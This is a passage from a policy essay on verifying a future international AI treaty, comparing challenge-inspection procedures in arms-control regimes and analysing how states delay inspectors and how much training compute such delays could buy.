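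The verifier does not have to treat every alert as an accusation, though. It can tolerate many false alerts at the private steps, but very few at the formal challenge. If it still has more unexplained alerts than it can inspect, it should choose among them at random. With 60 unexplained alerts and 30 visits a year, random selection would give each alert a 50% chance of a visit. Always skipping the weakest alerts would save just as much work, but an operator could then avoid every visit by keeping its signal weak.

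## How a challenge inspection is requested and approved

If private checks cannot explain an alert, someone must formally request that inspectors enter the building. Under the treaties that an AI agreement would probably copy, the inspectorate cannot always make this request itself. Only a member state can request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example. If an AI treaty had the same rule, an agency that owned the meter and had monitored it for weeks would still need a government willing to accuse another government.

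### The chemical convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out its inspections. Under the convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member may request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member must allow it. The request must include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The requesting member sends it to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time.

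The inspection then goes ahead unless the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The Council can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and it needs a three-quarters majority of all its members. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

The convention's text, published by the OPCW, gives the Council 41 members, so blocking a request takes 31 votes. The request goes ahead if any 11 members vote against the block, abstain or stay away. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, they still count towards the 41, so nine others are enough. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, says the Council's other decisions of substance need two-thirds of its members, or 28 votes. These presumably include a finding that a state broke the rules, although he notes that the convention is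 vague about who makes one. An inspection can therefore go ahead with much less support than such a finding would probably need.

The deadlines are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Within 24 hours of their landing, it must accept the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site or propose a different one that includes the whole of it. It must bring the inspectors to the boundary within 36 hours of landing. If the two sides still disagree, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours, after which the accused state's boundary applies. The inspectors must have access within 108 hours of landing, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours.

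Even with the shortest notice, a state can therefore have five days between learning of the request and admitting inspectors. For most declared facilities the limit is 39 hours, which covers the notice period, 24 hours to reach the boundary and three hours for a briefing. An AI treaty could also set different limits for declared and undeclared sites, but both of these periods are far longer than the four hours the example site would need for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. On only 700 accelerators, the same run would be less than a third complete after five days.

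The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. A draft of the final report is due within 20 days of the inspection, and the final version within 30. The Council then considers whether the accused broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs.

### Nuclear inspections

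The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default, with an inspection going ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council vote for it. This means 22 members can prevent an inspection by withholding their votes. The Council has 96 hours to decide, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. A state may base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring network, on technical information it has gathered itself in line with international law, or on both. No state has used this procedure, because the treaty is not in force.

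In the Lop Nur case, the treaty's limit on the size of an inspection area might have been a difficulty, in addition to getting 30 votes. The area can be no larger than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two signals of June 2020 are about 60 kilometres apart, so a single inspection could not have covered both.

The IAEA can itself request a special inspection, without a formal accusation from another state, if it considers the information it has from the state to be inspected inadequate. In February 1993, it asked to inspect two sites at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. Scher and colleagues note that intelligence from other states had prompted the request. North Korea refused. The agency's board backed the request later that month, but the agency could not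 force North Korea to open the sites, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Complementary access is a milder procedure that the IAEA introduced in 1997, partly because of such cases. States that have accepted an additional protocol must let inspectors check for undeclared nuclear material and activities. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site for another reason. It can visit nuclear sites this way without suspecting a violation, so a visit does not imply an accusation.

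### Quotas and the dispute of 1963

States can also agree in advance on how many inspections to allow. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not reliably tell small underground tests from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. It had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three and suspected that the inspectors would be spies. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

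In von Stengel's model, raising the number of inspections from three to seven cuts a violator's expected gain over 12 months from 0.55 to 0.10. American inspectors would have used seismometer readings to choose where to go, so three visits might have deterred more cheating than the model suggests.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. The inspecting side gave 16 hours' notice of its inspectors' arrival and named the site only after they had landed. The host then had nine hours to take them there. Neither side had to give a reason for an inspection, but these inspections covered only sites on an agreed list, so they could not be used to search for a secret one.

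The table compares these procedures with the Scher draft's.

| Procedure | Who can ask | Evidence needed | What can stop it | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | All appropriate information behind the concern | 31 of 41 Council members vote against it within 12 hours | 12 hours' notice; access within 108 hours of landing |
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | Any member state | Monitoring data or the state's own technical information | Fewer than 30 of 51 Council members vote for it | Vote within 96 hours; arrival within six days |
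| IAEA special inspection | The agency | The agency finds its information inadequate | The state withholds its agreement, though the board can demand access | None in hours |
| IAEA complementary access | The agency | None on nuclear sites; elsewhere, often a question about the state's declaration | No vote needed | 24 hours' notice, or two during another visit |
| 1987 missile treaty | Either side | None | The quota is used up, or the site is not on the list | 16 hours' notice; nine hours to reach the named site |
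| Scher draft | Any member state, or the Council itself | Credible information | Any one Council member | Access within 24 hours of approval; none for the decision |

### Why no state has used the chemical procedure

The OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections between 1997 and October 2017, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). It has also rehearsed challenge inspections, including one in the United States in 2001, but no state has requested a real one.

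Syria makes it hard to believe that the lack of requests is due to good compliance. Greengarden cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the country's civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government, which joined the convention in 2013. After a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three suspected weapons sites. They aimed 76 missiles at one of them, the Barzah research centre, so they had enough information to name it in a request for a challenge inspection. OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice under a separate Council decision and had seen nothing that broke the convention.

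One explanation is a legal dispute over consultation. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before it can request a challenge inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the treaty text seems to support the EU's position. It says states "should, whenever possible" consult first, but this does not affect their right to an inspection. Greengarden adds that negotiators deliberately weakened the passage, which earlier said states "shall" consult. The dispute could make a request unpleasant, but it does not look like enough to have prevented one for nearly three decades.

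States may also fear retaliation, since an accused government can demand an inspection of its accuser. Greengarden suggests that several states make the original request together, and predicts that the Council would block a retaliatory request as frivolous. That prediction looks too optimistic, because blocking any request takes 31 votes and a small group of the accused state's friends could prevent that.

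Another fear is that the accused state would refuse an inspection, which would show that the procedure does not work. Greengarden thinks Syria might well have refused and that a refusal would have damaged the procedure for everyone.

Trapp's history of the OPCW suggests that habit also played a part. The organisation tried to avoid calling administrative failings "non-compliance" and treated them as problems to solve with advice and technical help. This worked well for late declarations and missing laws. But Trapp sees chemical attacks as a different kind of problem that needs a swift response, so the cooperative culture explains the quiet early years better than it explains the handling of Syria.

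By then, states also had less confrontational options. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions to Syria without a challenge request. LB.ua's *Росія понад 12,5 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026) reports that three technical assistance missions in Ukraine confirmed riot-control agents in samples Ukraine provided. Ukraine says it has documented more than 12,500 Russian uses of munitions containing hazardous chemicals. A challenge inspection of a Russian depot might add little, because the convention lets states keep riot-control agents for policing and the dispute is about their battlefield use.

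Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose proposal for AI is described below, argue that states do not invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. This fits Syria, which Russia backed, although Russia could not have blocked an inspection by itself. Greengarden counted 12 Council members that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the air strikes. The United States, one of the 12, could not have voted on its own request, but the other 11 were enough to prevent a block. Russia now has little support in the organisation. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a Council seat, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*.

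An accused state's patron probably matters more after an inspection, when it can dispute the findings and veto penalties in the UN Security Council. An accuser could therefore risk retaliation and a public refusal for a result that might change nothing. This seems the most convincing explanation of why no government requested a challenge inspection in Syria, though governments have not published their reasons, which may have differed.

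Inspectors in Syria might well have found something if they had gone to the right place. The government that replaced Assad's cooperated with the OPCW, and in August 2026 they destroyed 42 munitions left over from the old chemical weapons programme, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

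### Inspections in the draft AI agreement

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member state could request one on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, a phrase the draft does not define. The treaty's analysts could also bring a case to the Executive Council, which could ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. An inspection would then need the consent of every Council member, whereas under the chemical convention it goes ahead unless that treaty's Executive Council votes to block it.

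The draft does not exclude an accused state from the decision, so the United States or China, the Council's first members, could block an inspection of its own data centres or an ally's. Under the chemical convention's rule, a Council with only these two members could not stop an American request to inspect a Chinese site, because neither could vote.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, takes a middle course by proposing a 15-member Council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A simple majority could approve an inspection, so no state would have a veto. This would make it much easier to get inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre, but it would also give those two governments more reason to stay out of the treaty. Scher and colleagues defend their small Council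 on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies.

Once the Council approved an inspection, the host state would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from another member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The chemical convention does not allow inspectors to search departing staff or their cars. The stricter rule makes sense for AI because a storage device is much easier to carry out than a production line.

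The 24-hour limit is less strict than it looks, because the Council has no deadline for its own decision. The draft has a separate procedure for raising concerns, in which the accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the chemical convention's ten days because AI develops quickly, and they think even five may be too long. If a state used this procedure first, those five days could pass before the Council began to discuss an inspection.

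Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors, and the treaty's technical body would keep lists of acceptable people ready. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Requests from all other countries would count toward that limit, so one accuser could use up inspections that another needed later.

The draft gives an accused state a reason not to use its veto. If other measures fail, a member with credible evidence could sabotage or even bomb the hardware of a state that it believed was developing superintelligence. An innocent state might therefore be safer consenting to an inspection. But the veto also makes it more likely that a frustrated accuser would launch missiles based on its intelligence, without a challenge inspection, as the United States and its allies did at Barzah.

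### Inspections without an accuser

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) proposes that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their wider design on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used inspectors from an international organisation in 4.9%. Treaties with more members used such inspectors in 47.4% of cases. These inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. The researchers conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as its main tool and visits as a backup.

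These figures show what states have agreed to, not necessarily what worked. The coding may also miss some provisions. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means come from two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that such protection would be new in a treaty with many members, but Scher and colleagues point to similar wording in the 1996 test-ban treaty.

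The proposal for automatic triggers has a partial precedent in the IAEA's complementary access. States also seem far more willing to use inspections that involve no accusation. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of these in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

The most obvious problem with automatic inspections is false positives. At the error rates from the simulations, 500 compliant sites would produce about 180 false alerts a year. If each alert led to an 84-hour inspection, the inspectorate would need fewer than two teams on site on average, and each site would have a needless inspection about once every three years, which sounds tolerable. Automatic inspections might also be justified on weaker evidence than a formal challenge, because they would do less harm to an innocent state's reputation.

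It would become much less tolerable if many false alerts shared a cause, such as a nightly batch job or a software update. Someone would need the authority to cancel obviously unnecessary inspections, and governments would then pressure whoever held it. The Scher draft's limit of 20 inspections per country would also be far too low. If half of the 500 sites were in one country, false alerts alone could use up its 20 inspections in less than three months.

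Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that would use electricity-grid data, chip exports, patterns in cloud services and readings that operators share voluntarily. Ordinary grid data are recorded far too infrequently to show a training run's cadence, and a violator could refuse to share readings. A meter owned by the verifier would be a much better trigger, but only at declared sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to future work, so nobody can yet estimate their system's error rate.

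Automatic triggers would work well where the evidence is already open to everyone. The inspectorate could show a meter's readings to every member without exposing a spy or revealing what a satellite can see. This is harder for a state requesting an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the Director-General forwards its request to the accused state. The requesting state may lose a source if it includes its best intelligence, but leaving that out makes the request look weaker.

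The Scher draft has a more severe version of the same problem. It contains a promise to protect confidential information, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. An American tip about a secret Chinese data centre would apparently have to go to China. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to share its best evidence on those terms, and an automatic system could not act on evidence it never received. So a treaty would still need to let states request inspections, especially of undeclared sites where the verifier has no meter.

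States could also use inspections to harass rivals or spy on them. The chemical convention tries to prevent this by letting the Council block abusive requests, charging costs to the accuser and keeping nationals of both states off the team. Automatic triggers would help somewhat, because a government could not simply choose which rival laboratory to inspect, but it might still be able to provoke an alert there. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, classifiers mistook inference requests sent at regular intervals for training, and a paying customer can send such requests. The inspectorate would have to check where the inference requests came from before it sent a team.

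Even a perfect trigger for inspections would solve only part of the problem that Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify. It would spare other states the risk of making an accusation, but a powerful ally of the accused state could still dispute the findings or veto the penalties. The accused state could also refuse to admit inspectors, as North Korea did when an agency requested access.

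## How the inspected state's military can delay access

A government can agree to an inspection and then spend weeks arguing about flights, gates and rooms, so it rarely has to refuse inspectors outright, as North Korea did in 1993. The armed forces often control these details because they guard the site, run the airspace above it and decide who is a security risk.

Iraq is the best-documented case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear programme. In May 1991, Iraq promised that UNSCOM's staff could enter and leave "without delay or hindrance", according to a White House chronology. A United Nations chronology lists obstruction in almost every year until 1998.

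### Before the inspectors arrive

A government can start by disputing the request. It can say that the evidence is too thin, or that the accuser should have consulted it first, as China, Iran and Russia argue under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The inspectors then need visas, landing rights and the host's approval of each team member. In January 1993, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM fly into the country in its own aircraft. It gave way on 19 January, the day France, Britain and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq. In October 1997, Iraq demanded that UNSCOM's American staff leave, and on 13 November it expelled them. UNSCOM withdrew most of its other staff, and inspections resumed on 22 November after Russia negotiated their return. Two months later, Iraq stopped cooperating with one team, saying it had too many Americans and Britons.

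The Scher draft's lists of pre-approved inspectors would prevent such arguments only if a state could not remove names later. In May 2025, two IAEA inspectors took some pages describing the inside of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The agency returned the pages within two weeks and apologised for the oversight. Iran still withdrew its approval of both inspectors, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which calls the decision unjustified because the inspectors had not breached confidentiality.

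### At the gate

Soldiers may need to delay inspectors for only a few minutes for equipment to be driven away. On 28 June 1991, a UN team arrived at a site in Fallujah, told the Iraqi authorities that it was making a challenge inspection and demanded that nobody move anything. While the inspectors waited for permission to enter, they could see the equipment they were looking for, calutrons, which enrich uranium with magnets, already loaded onto vehicles. UNSCOM's head said that the drivers left through a southern exit "after some minutes". When inspectors went to photograph the vehicles, soldiers fired into the air and tried to seize the cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis Fire Shots to Bar U.N. Look at Suspect Site* (1991). Inspectors later seized and destroyed the equipment.

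Inspectors can take longer to leave a site than to enter it. In September 1991, IAEA inspectors found a large collection of documents about Iraq's attempts to build a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials confiscated some of them, and when the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, Iraq would not let them leave with it. The team spent four days in the site's car park, until the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement. Inspectors who had copied a data centre's logs could face the same problem, so a treaty should give them the right to leave with their copies.

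In March 1996, Iraq made UNSCOM teams wait up to 17 hours to enter five other sites. In July 1992, UNSCOM had reliable information that Iraq's Ministry of Agriculture held weapons archives, but Iraq kept inspectors out for about three weeks. Evidence the inspectors later gathered suggested that someone had removed material in the meantime.

The two sides may also disagree about where a site ends. In February 1998, the UN had to send a team to survey the size and perimeter of eight Iraqi "presidential sites" before it could agree on terms for inspecting them. A data-centre campus could cause similar disputes, because several buildings may share a substation and a network. If the boundary excludes a neighbouring building, inspectors cannot follow a cable into it.

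### When the site is dangerous

Inspectors find it harder to dispute a delay justified by safety than one justified by secrecy, because the danger is often real. After the chlorine attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, an OPCW fact-finding team reached Damascus on 14 April. Syrian government forces had just retaken the town, and Russian military police were patrolling it. Syrian and Russian officials told the OPCW they still had to resolve security problems before the team could enter. When a UN security team went to check the route, a crowd gathered at one site, and at another the team came under small-arms fire and someone set off an explosive. The inspectors first entered Douma on 21 April, two weeks after the attack.

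The United States suggested that Russia had used the delay to tamper with the site, which Russia denied. The shooting shows that the danger was real, but not that the whole delay was necessary. The inspectors also relied for their safety on the forces of two governments that had an interest in the findings.

An operator could close part of a data centre after an electrical fire or battery damage. Inspectors could check these hazards more easily than those of a recent battlefield, particularly if they brought their own electrical engineer. A state at war could still plausibly say that any large data centre was unsafe to visit.

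### Military sites and managed access

Parchin is a large military complex southeast of Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a steel chamber in a building there, and in January 2012 it asked to see the building. Iran replied that Parchin was a conventional military site, that inspectors had already visited other parts of it in 2005, and that the two sides must first agree on how to handle all of the agency's remaining questions. Satellite images then showed demolition, earth-moving and new asphalt around the building. The IAEA's Director General entered it on 20 September 2015, more than three and a half years after the request. By then, the agency could no longer establish with confidence what had happened there.

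Iran could delay the IAEA's access to Parchin just by keeping the talks about access going, without having to prove that the site was outside its agreement with the agency.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited how long such talks could last. If the IAEA asked to visit a suspicious undeclared site, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on access or on another way to settle the concern. If they failed, a joint commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by consensus or with the votes of five of its eight members. Iran then had three days to comply, for a maximum of 24 days in total.

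Western governments and the EU held five of the eight votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision. But the 24-day limit started only when the agency requested access. Before that, the agency had to explain its concern and give Iran a chance to answer, and this stage had no deadline. Iran could also have kept inspectors out of a building for three weeks, as Iraq did at its Ministry of Agriculture, and still met the limit. Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal in February 2021.

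Iraq made the same kind of claim for whole categories of sites. In June 1996, UNSCOM accepted special procedures for sites that Iraq called "sensitive", to address its security concerns. Iraq was meant to freeze all movement there while inspectors waited. On 13 September 1997, an inspector in a UN helicopter tried to photograph vehicles moving inside one such site, and an Iraqi officer on board manhandled him. Two days later, Iraq failed to freeze movement at another site. On 17 September, inspectors waiting outside a third site filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a river.

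Iraq then declared presidential sites completely off limits. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had to travel to Baghdad to negotiate the terms of access. Inspectors got into all eight sites only in early April 1998, about six months after Iraq had first turned them away from such sites.

Negotiated compromises like these, which limit what inspectors may see, are called managed access. They can be a sensible way to protect secrets, but they work badly if the two sides start negotiating only when inspectors are at the gate. In 1996, UNSCOM still had to bargain for entry even though a Security Council resolution demanded immediate access.

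### Iran since June 2025

Iran's current dispute with the IAEA involves most of these arguments. It began with Israel's bombing of Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, which the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran agreed that they should stop work.

On 2 July, Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council, whose members include senior military commanders, judged that certain conditions had been met. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that all cooperation would now go through this council, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). JURIST's *Iran to cooperate with UN nuclear watchdog despite security concerns* reported his warning that radioactive material could spread and unexploded munitions could go off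 at the bombed sites.

In August, Iran proposed two rounds of negotiation over the damaged sites. The first would settle a general arrangement, after which Iran would have a month to submit a report on the sites. The two sides would then negotiate access. Under its own standards, the agency should have been checking Iran's highly enriched uranium every month.

Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement on inspections in Cairo on 9 September 2025, but the two signatories described it differently. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said it gave a clear understanding of the inspection procedures, while Araghchi said they would still have to discuss the nature of access. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* noted that neither side had published the text. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, after 72 days.

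According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency told Iran on 6 February 2026 that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and asked to inspect the complex. Iran replied the same day that the complex had come under illegal attack, and repeated that normal inspections were impracticable and incompatible with its "essential security considerations". Three weeks later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

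The United States and Iran reached an interim deal in June. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that it required Iran to give his inspectors access, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until there was a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran's ambassador replied that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

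In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks (Los Angeles Times, *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented access (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief added the condition that the agency first condemn the attacks (JNS, *Iran*).

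By early December 2026, inspectors had been unable to visit the bombed sites for almost 18 months. They had also lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency does not know the exact location of one enrichment plant in Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to see for the first time on the day the 2025 attacks began.

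### Why an innocent state might delay

A state that obeys the treaty may still have good reasons to delay inspectors. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. A state must reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when rivals cannot check compliance from outside and when permitted and prohibited work happen in the same building.

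Both conditions could easily apply to a data centre. At the example site, a military intelligence agency might use 5,000 of the accelerators to analyse satellite images, which the treaty would allow because it is inference. Inspectors looking for a training run could still learn that the agency was there and how much computing it used. They might also notice that the whole site depended on one substation, which would be very useful information for an air force planning an attack.

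Iraq had grounds for this fear. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iran's parliament has accused the IAEA of helping to prepare for the Israeli attacks. Whether or not that is true, an officer who has seen his country's inspected sites bombed will probably be reluctant to show inspectors the rest. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Such a reward could tempt anyone with access to inspection records.

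Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover even very sensitive uses. They call the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They are still fairly optimistic that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. They mainly propose installing verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could analyse sensitive records without showing them to people.

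Daley is more doubtful in an August 2026 article for the defence website War on the Rocks. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. A monitor checking compliance might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Those facts could also show how quickly the inspected country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and which sites support national-security work.

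Daley argues that designers should separate the evidence of compliance from the secret, a property he calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to check for itself what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore what they should not see. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this is possible for AI data centres when the other side is a hostile state.

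He also expects the trade-off to get worse as AI improves. Software better at finding a hidden training run will also be better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking data, including data the verifier collected years earlier. A state therefore has to worry about what its rival's future systems might find in today's records. Months of readings from the meter at the example site, for instance, would show when the site failed and how long it took to recover.

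If Daley is right, better sensors could make militaries more reluctant to admit inspectors. But they could also make some visits unnecessary, if the sensor data alone can show whether the state is complying. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much else the sensors reveal, and a simple power meter reveals much less than a network tap or a copy of the logs.

### What delay buys

A violator can use a delay to remove evidence, or simply to keep training. The computation gained by training through a delay is

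$$C = N\,R\,u\,t$$

where $N$ is the number of accelerators, $R$ is the peak speed of each, $u$ is the share of that speed the run achieves, and $t$ is the length of the delay. At the example site, 70,000 accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and 40% use would perform 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 10 hours. The earlier figure of four hours assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use, so these estimates are more cautious.

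The table applies this speed to the delays described above. The last column assumes that the operator trains on only 700 accelerators.

| Delay | Length | FLOP gained, whole site | FLOP gained, 700 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait at the five Iraqi sites, March 1996 | 17 hours | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²² |
| Scher draft's limit, once the Council has approved | 24 hours | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²² |
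| Chemical convention's limit, after landing | 108 hours | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Douma, from Damascus to the first site visit | 7 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2015 Iran deal's limit | 24 days | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Iraq's presidential sites | About 6 months | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Iran's bombed sites, to early December 2026 | About 18 months | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Parchin | About 3 years 8 months | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

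If the treaty's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, an operator using the whole site could complete two banned runs within even the Scher draft's 24 hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 99 hours, so an operator could start it when the inspectors landed and finish before the chemical convention's 108-hour deadline. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes almost 14 months at this speed, so 108 hours would be enough for only about 1% of it. An operator starting from zero would need an obstruction like Iran's to finish such a run, but an operator who had already done nine-tenths of it would need only 41 more days.

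These figures are upper limits, because continuing to train during a dispute is risky at a site with a working meter. In 108 hours, the cadence tracker would score another 1,296 five-minute windows, any of which could provide evidence. A careful violator might therefore stop the run and gain no computation. It could also copy the half-trained model and continue training it elsewhere. An undeclared site has no meter, so the operator could keep training there without this risk.

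### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy is a fixed deadline for each step. It prevents open-ended talks like those over Parchin and makes it obvious when a state is late. The limit has to suit the technology. Traces of uranium can stay in a building for years, so 24 days may be tolerable for some nuclear violations, but that is far too long for a four-day training run. With a fixed deadline, a violator also knows exactly how long it can delay without breaking a rule. And a state can ignore the deadline, as Iraq did when it was required to give immediate access.

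A treaty could instead require the host to seal the site during talks over access. Guards at the exits might have stopped the trucks at Fallujah, but they would not stop the host from continuing to train a model inside or sending it out over the network. The verifier would also have to control the site's outside connections, which could cut off thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the dispute.

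Halting the accelerators would eliminate the computational gain. The Scher draft already requires operators to turn off hardware that the verifier cannot check, and a power meter can easily confirm that 70 megawatts of demand has disappeared. But turning the servers off erases their working memory, which inspectors might want to examine. The operator could leave them on but idle, although this is harder to verify. In Kimpson and colleagues' worst case for a single A100, total energy readings could not rule out hidden work equal to about a quarter of the card's capacity, even when the card had no declared work.

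A halt would also be expensive for an innocent operator. If an hour on one accelerator is worth, say, $2, idling the example site for 108 hours would cost about $15 million. A rival could exploit this, since twenty challenges a year, the Scher draft's maximum for one country, could shut a single site for 20 days even if inspectors always got in within 24 hours. The accuser could pay compensation when inspectors found nothing, but this would discourage honest requests too. A military that used the site for air defence or intelligence would probably refuse to stop, whatever the compensation.

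A partial halt might be easier to accept. The operator could keep a few thousand accelerators running for essential services, with the verifier's probes on each, and idle the rest. With 5,000 accelerators still running, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take almost six days instead of ten hours. Both sides would need to agree on the essential services before any alert, or they would also have to negotiate those at the gate.

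The treaty could also treat delay as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that states could count a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, or presume that it indicates a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The first option is fairer because the verifier does not have to guess what the state is hiding. The second gives the state a stronger incentive to grant access, but it would punish a state protecting a legitimate secret.

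Either rule needs someone to enforce it. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) criticizes Iran's failure to cooperate better even after the IAEA's board had given it extra time for more than a year. When the board finally reported Iran to the UN Security Council, Russia and China could veto any action, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Council was tougher on Iraq at first, but The Washington Institute says it was divided and its responses grew steadily more timid after 1993. A state that expects a similarly weak response may decide that a formal breach would harm it less than an inspection.

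Automatic penalties would depend less on a vote. For instance, members could stop selling chips to a state once it was 24 hours late in admitting inspectors, and resume when they got in. This would hurt a country that imports its accelerators much more than one that makes them. A rule that treated delay as proof of a violation could also turn a dispute over visas into a reason for war, because the Scher draft allows members to attack a state's hardware as a last resort.

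The most promising remedy is probably to negotiate access before a dispute arises. When a site registers, its operator and government could agree on the boundary, the inspectors' route, which rooms contain secret work and how to check them. Regular practice visits would test the arrangement. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would give the military fewer reasons to object. None of this helps at an undeclared site, and a government that wants to stall can always find a problem the plan did not cover.

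### Why delay does not prove guilt

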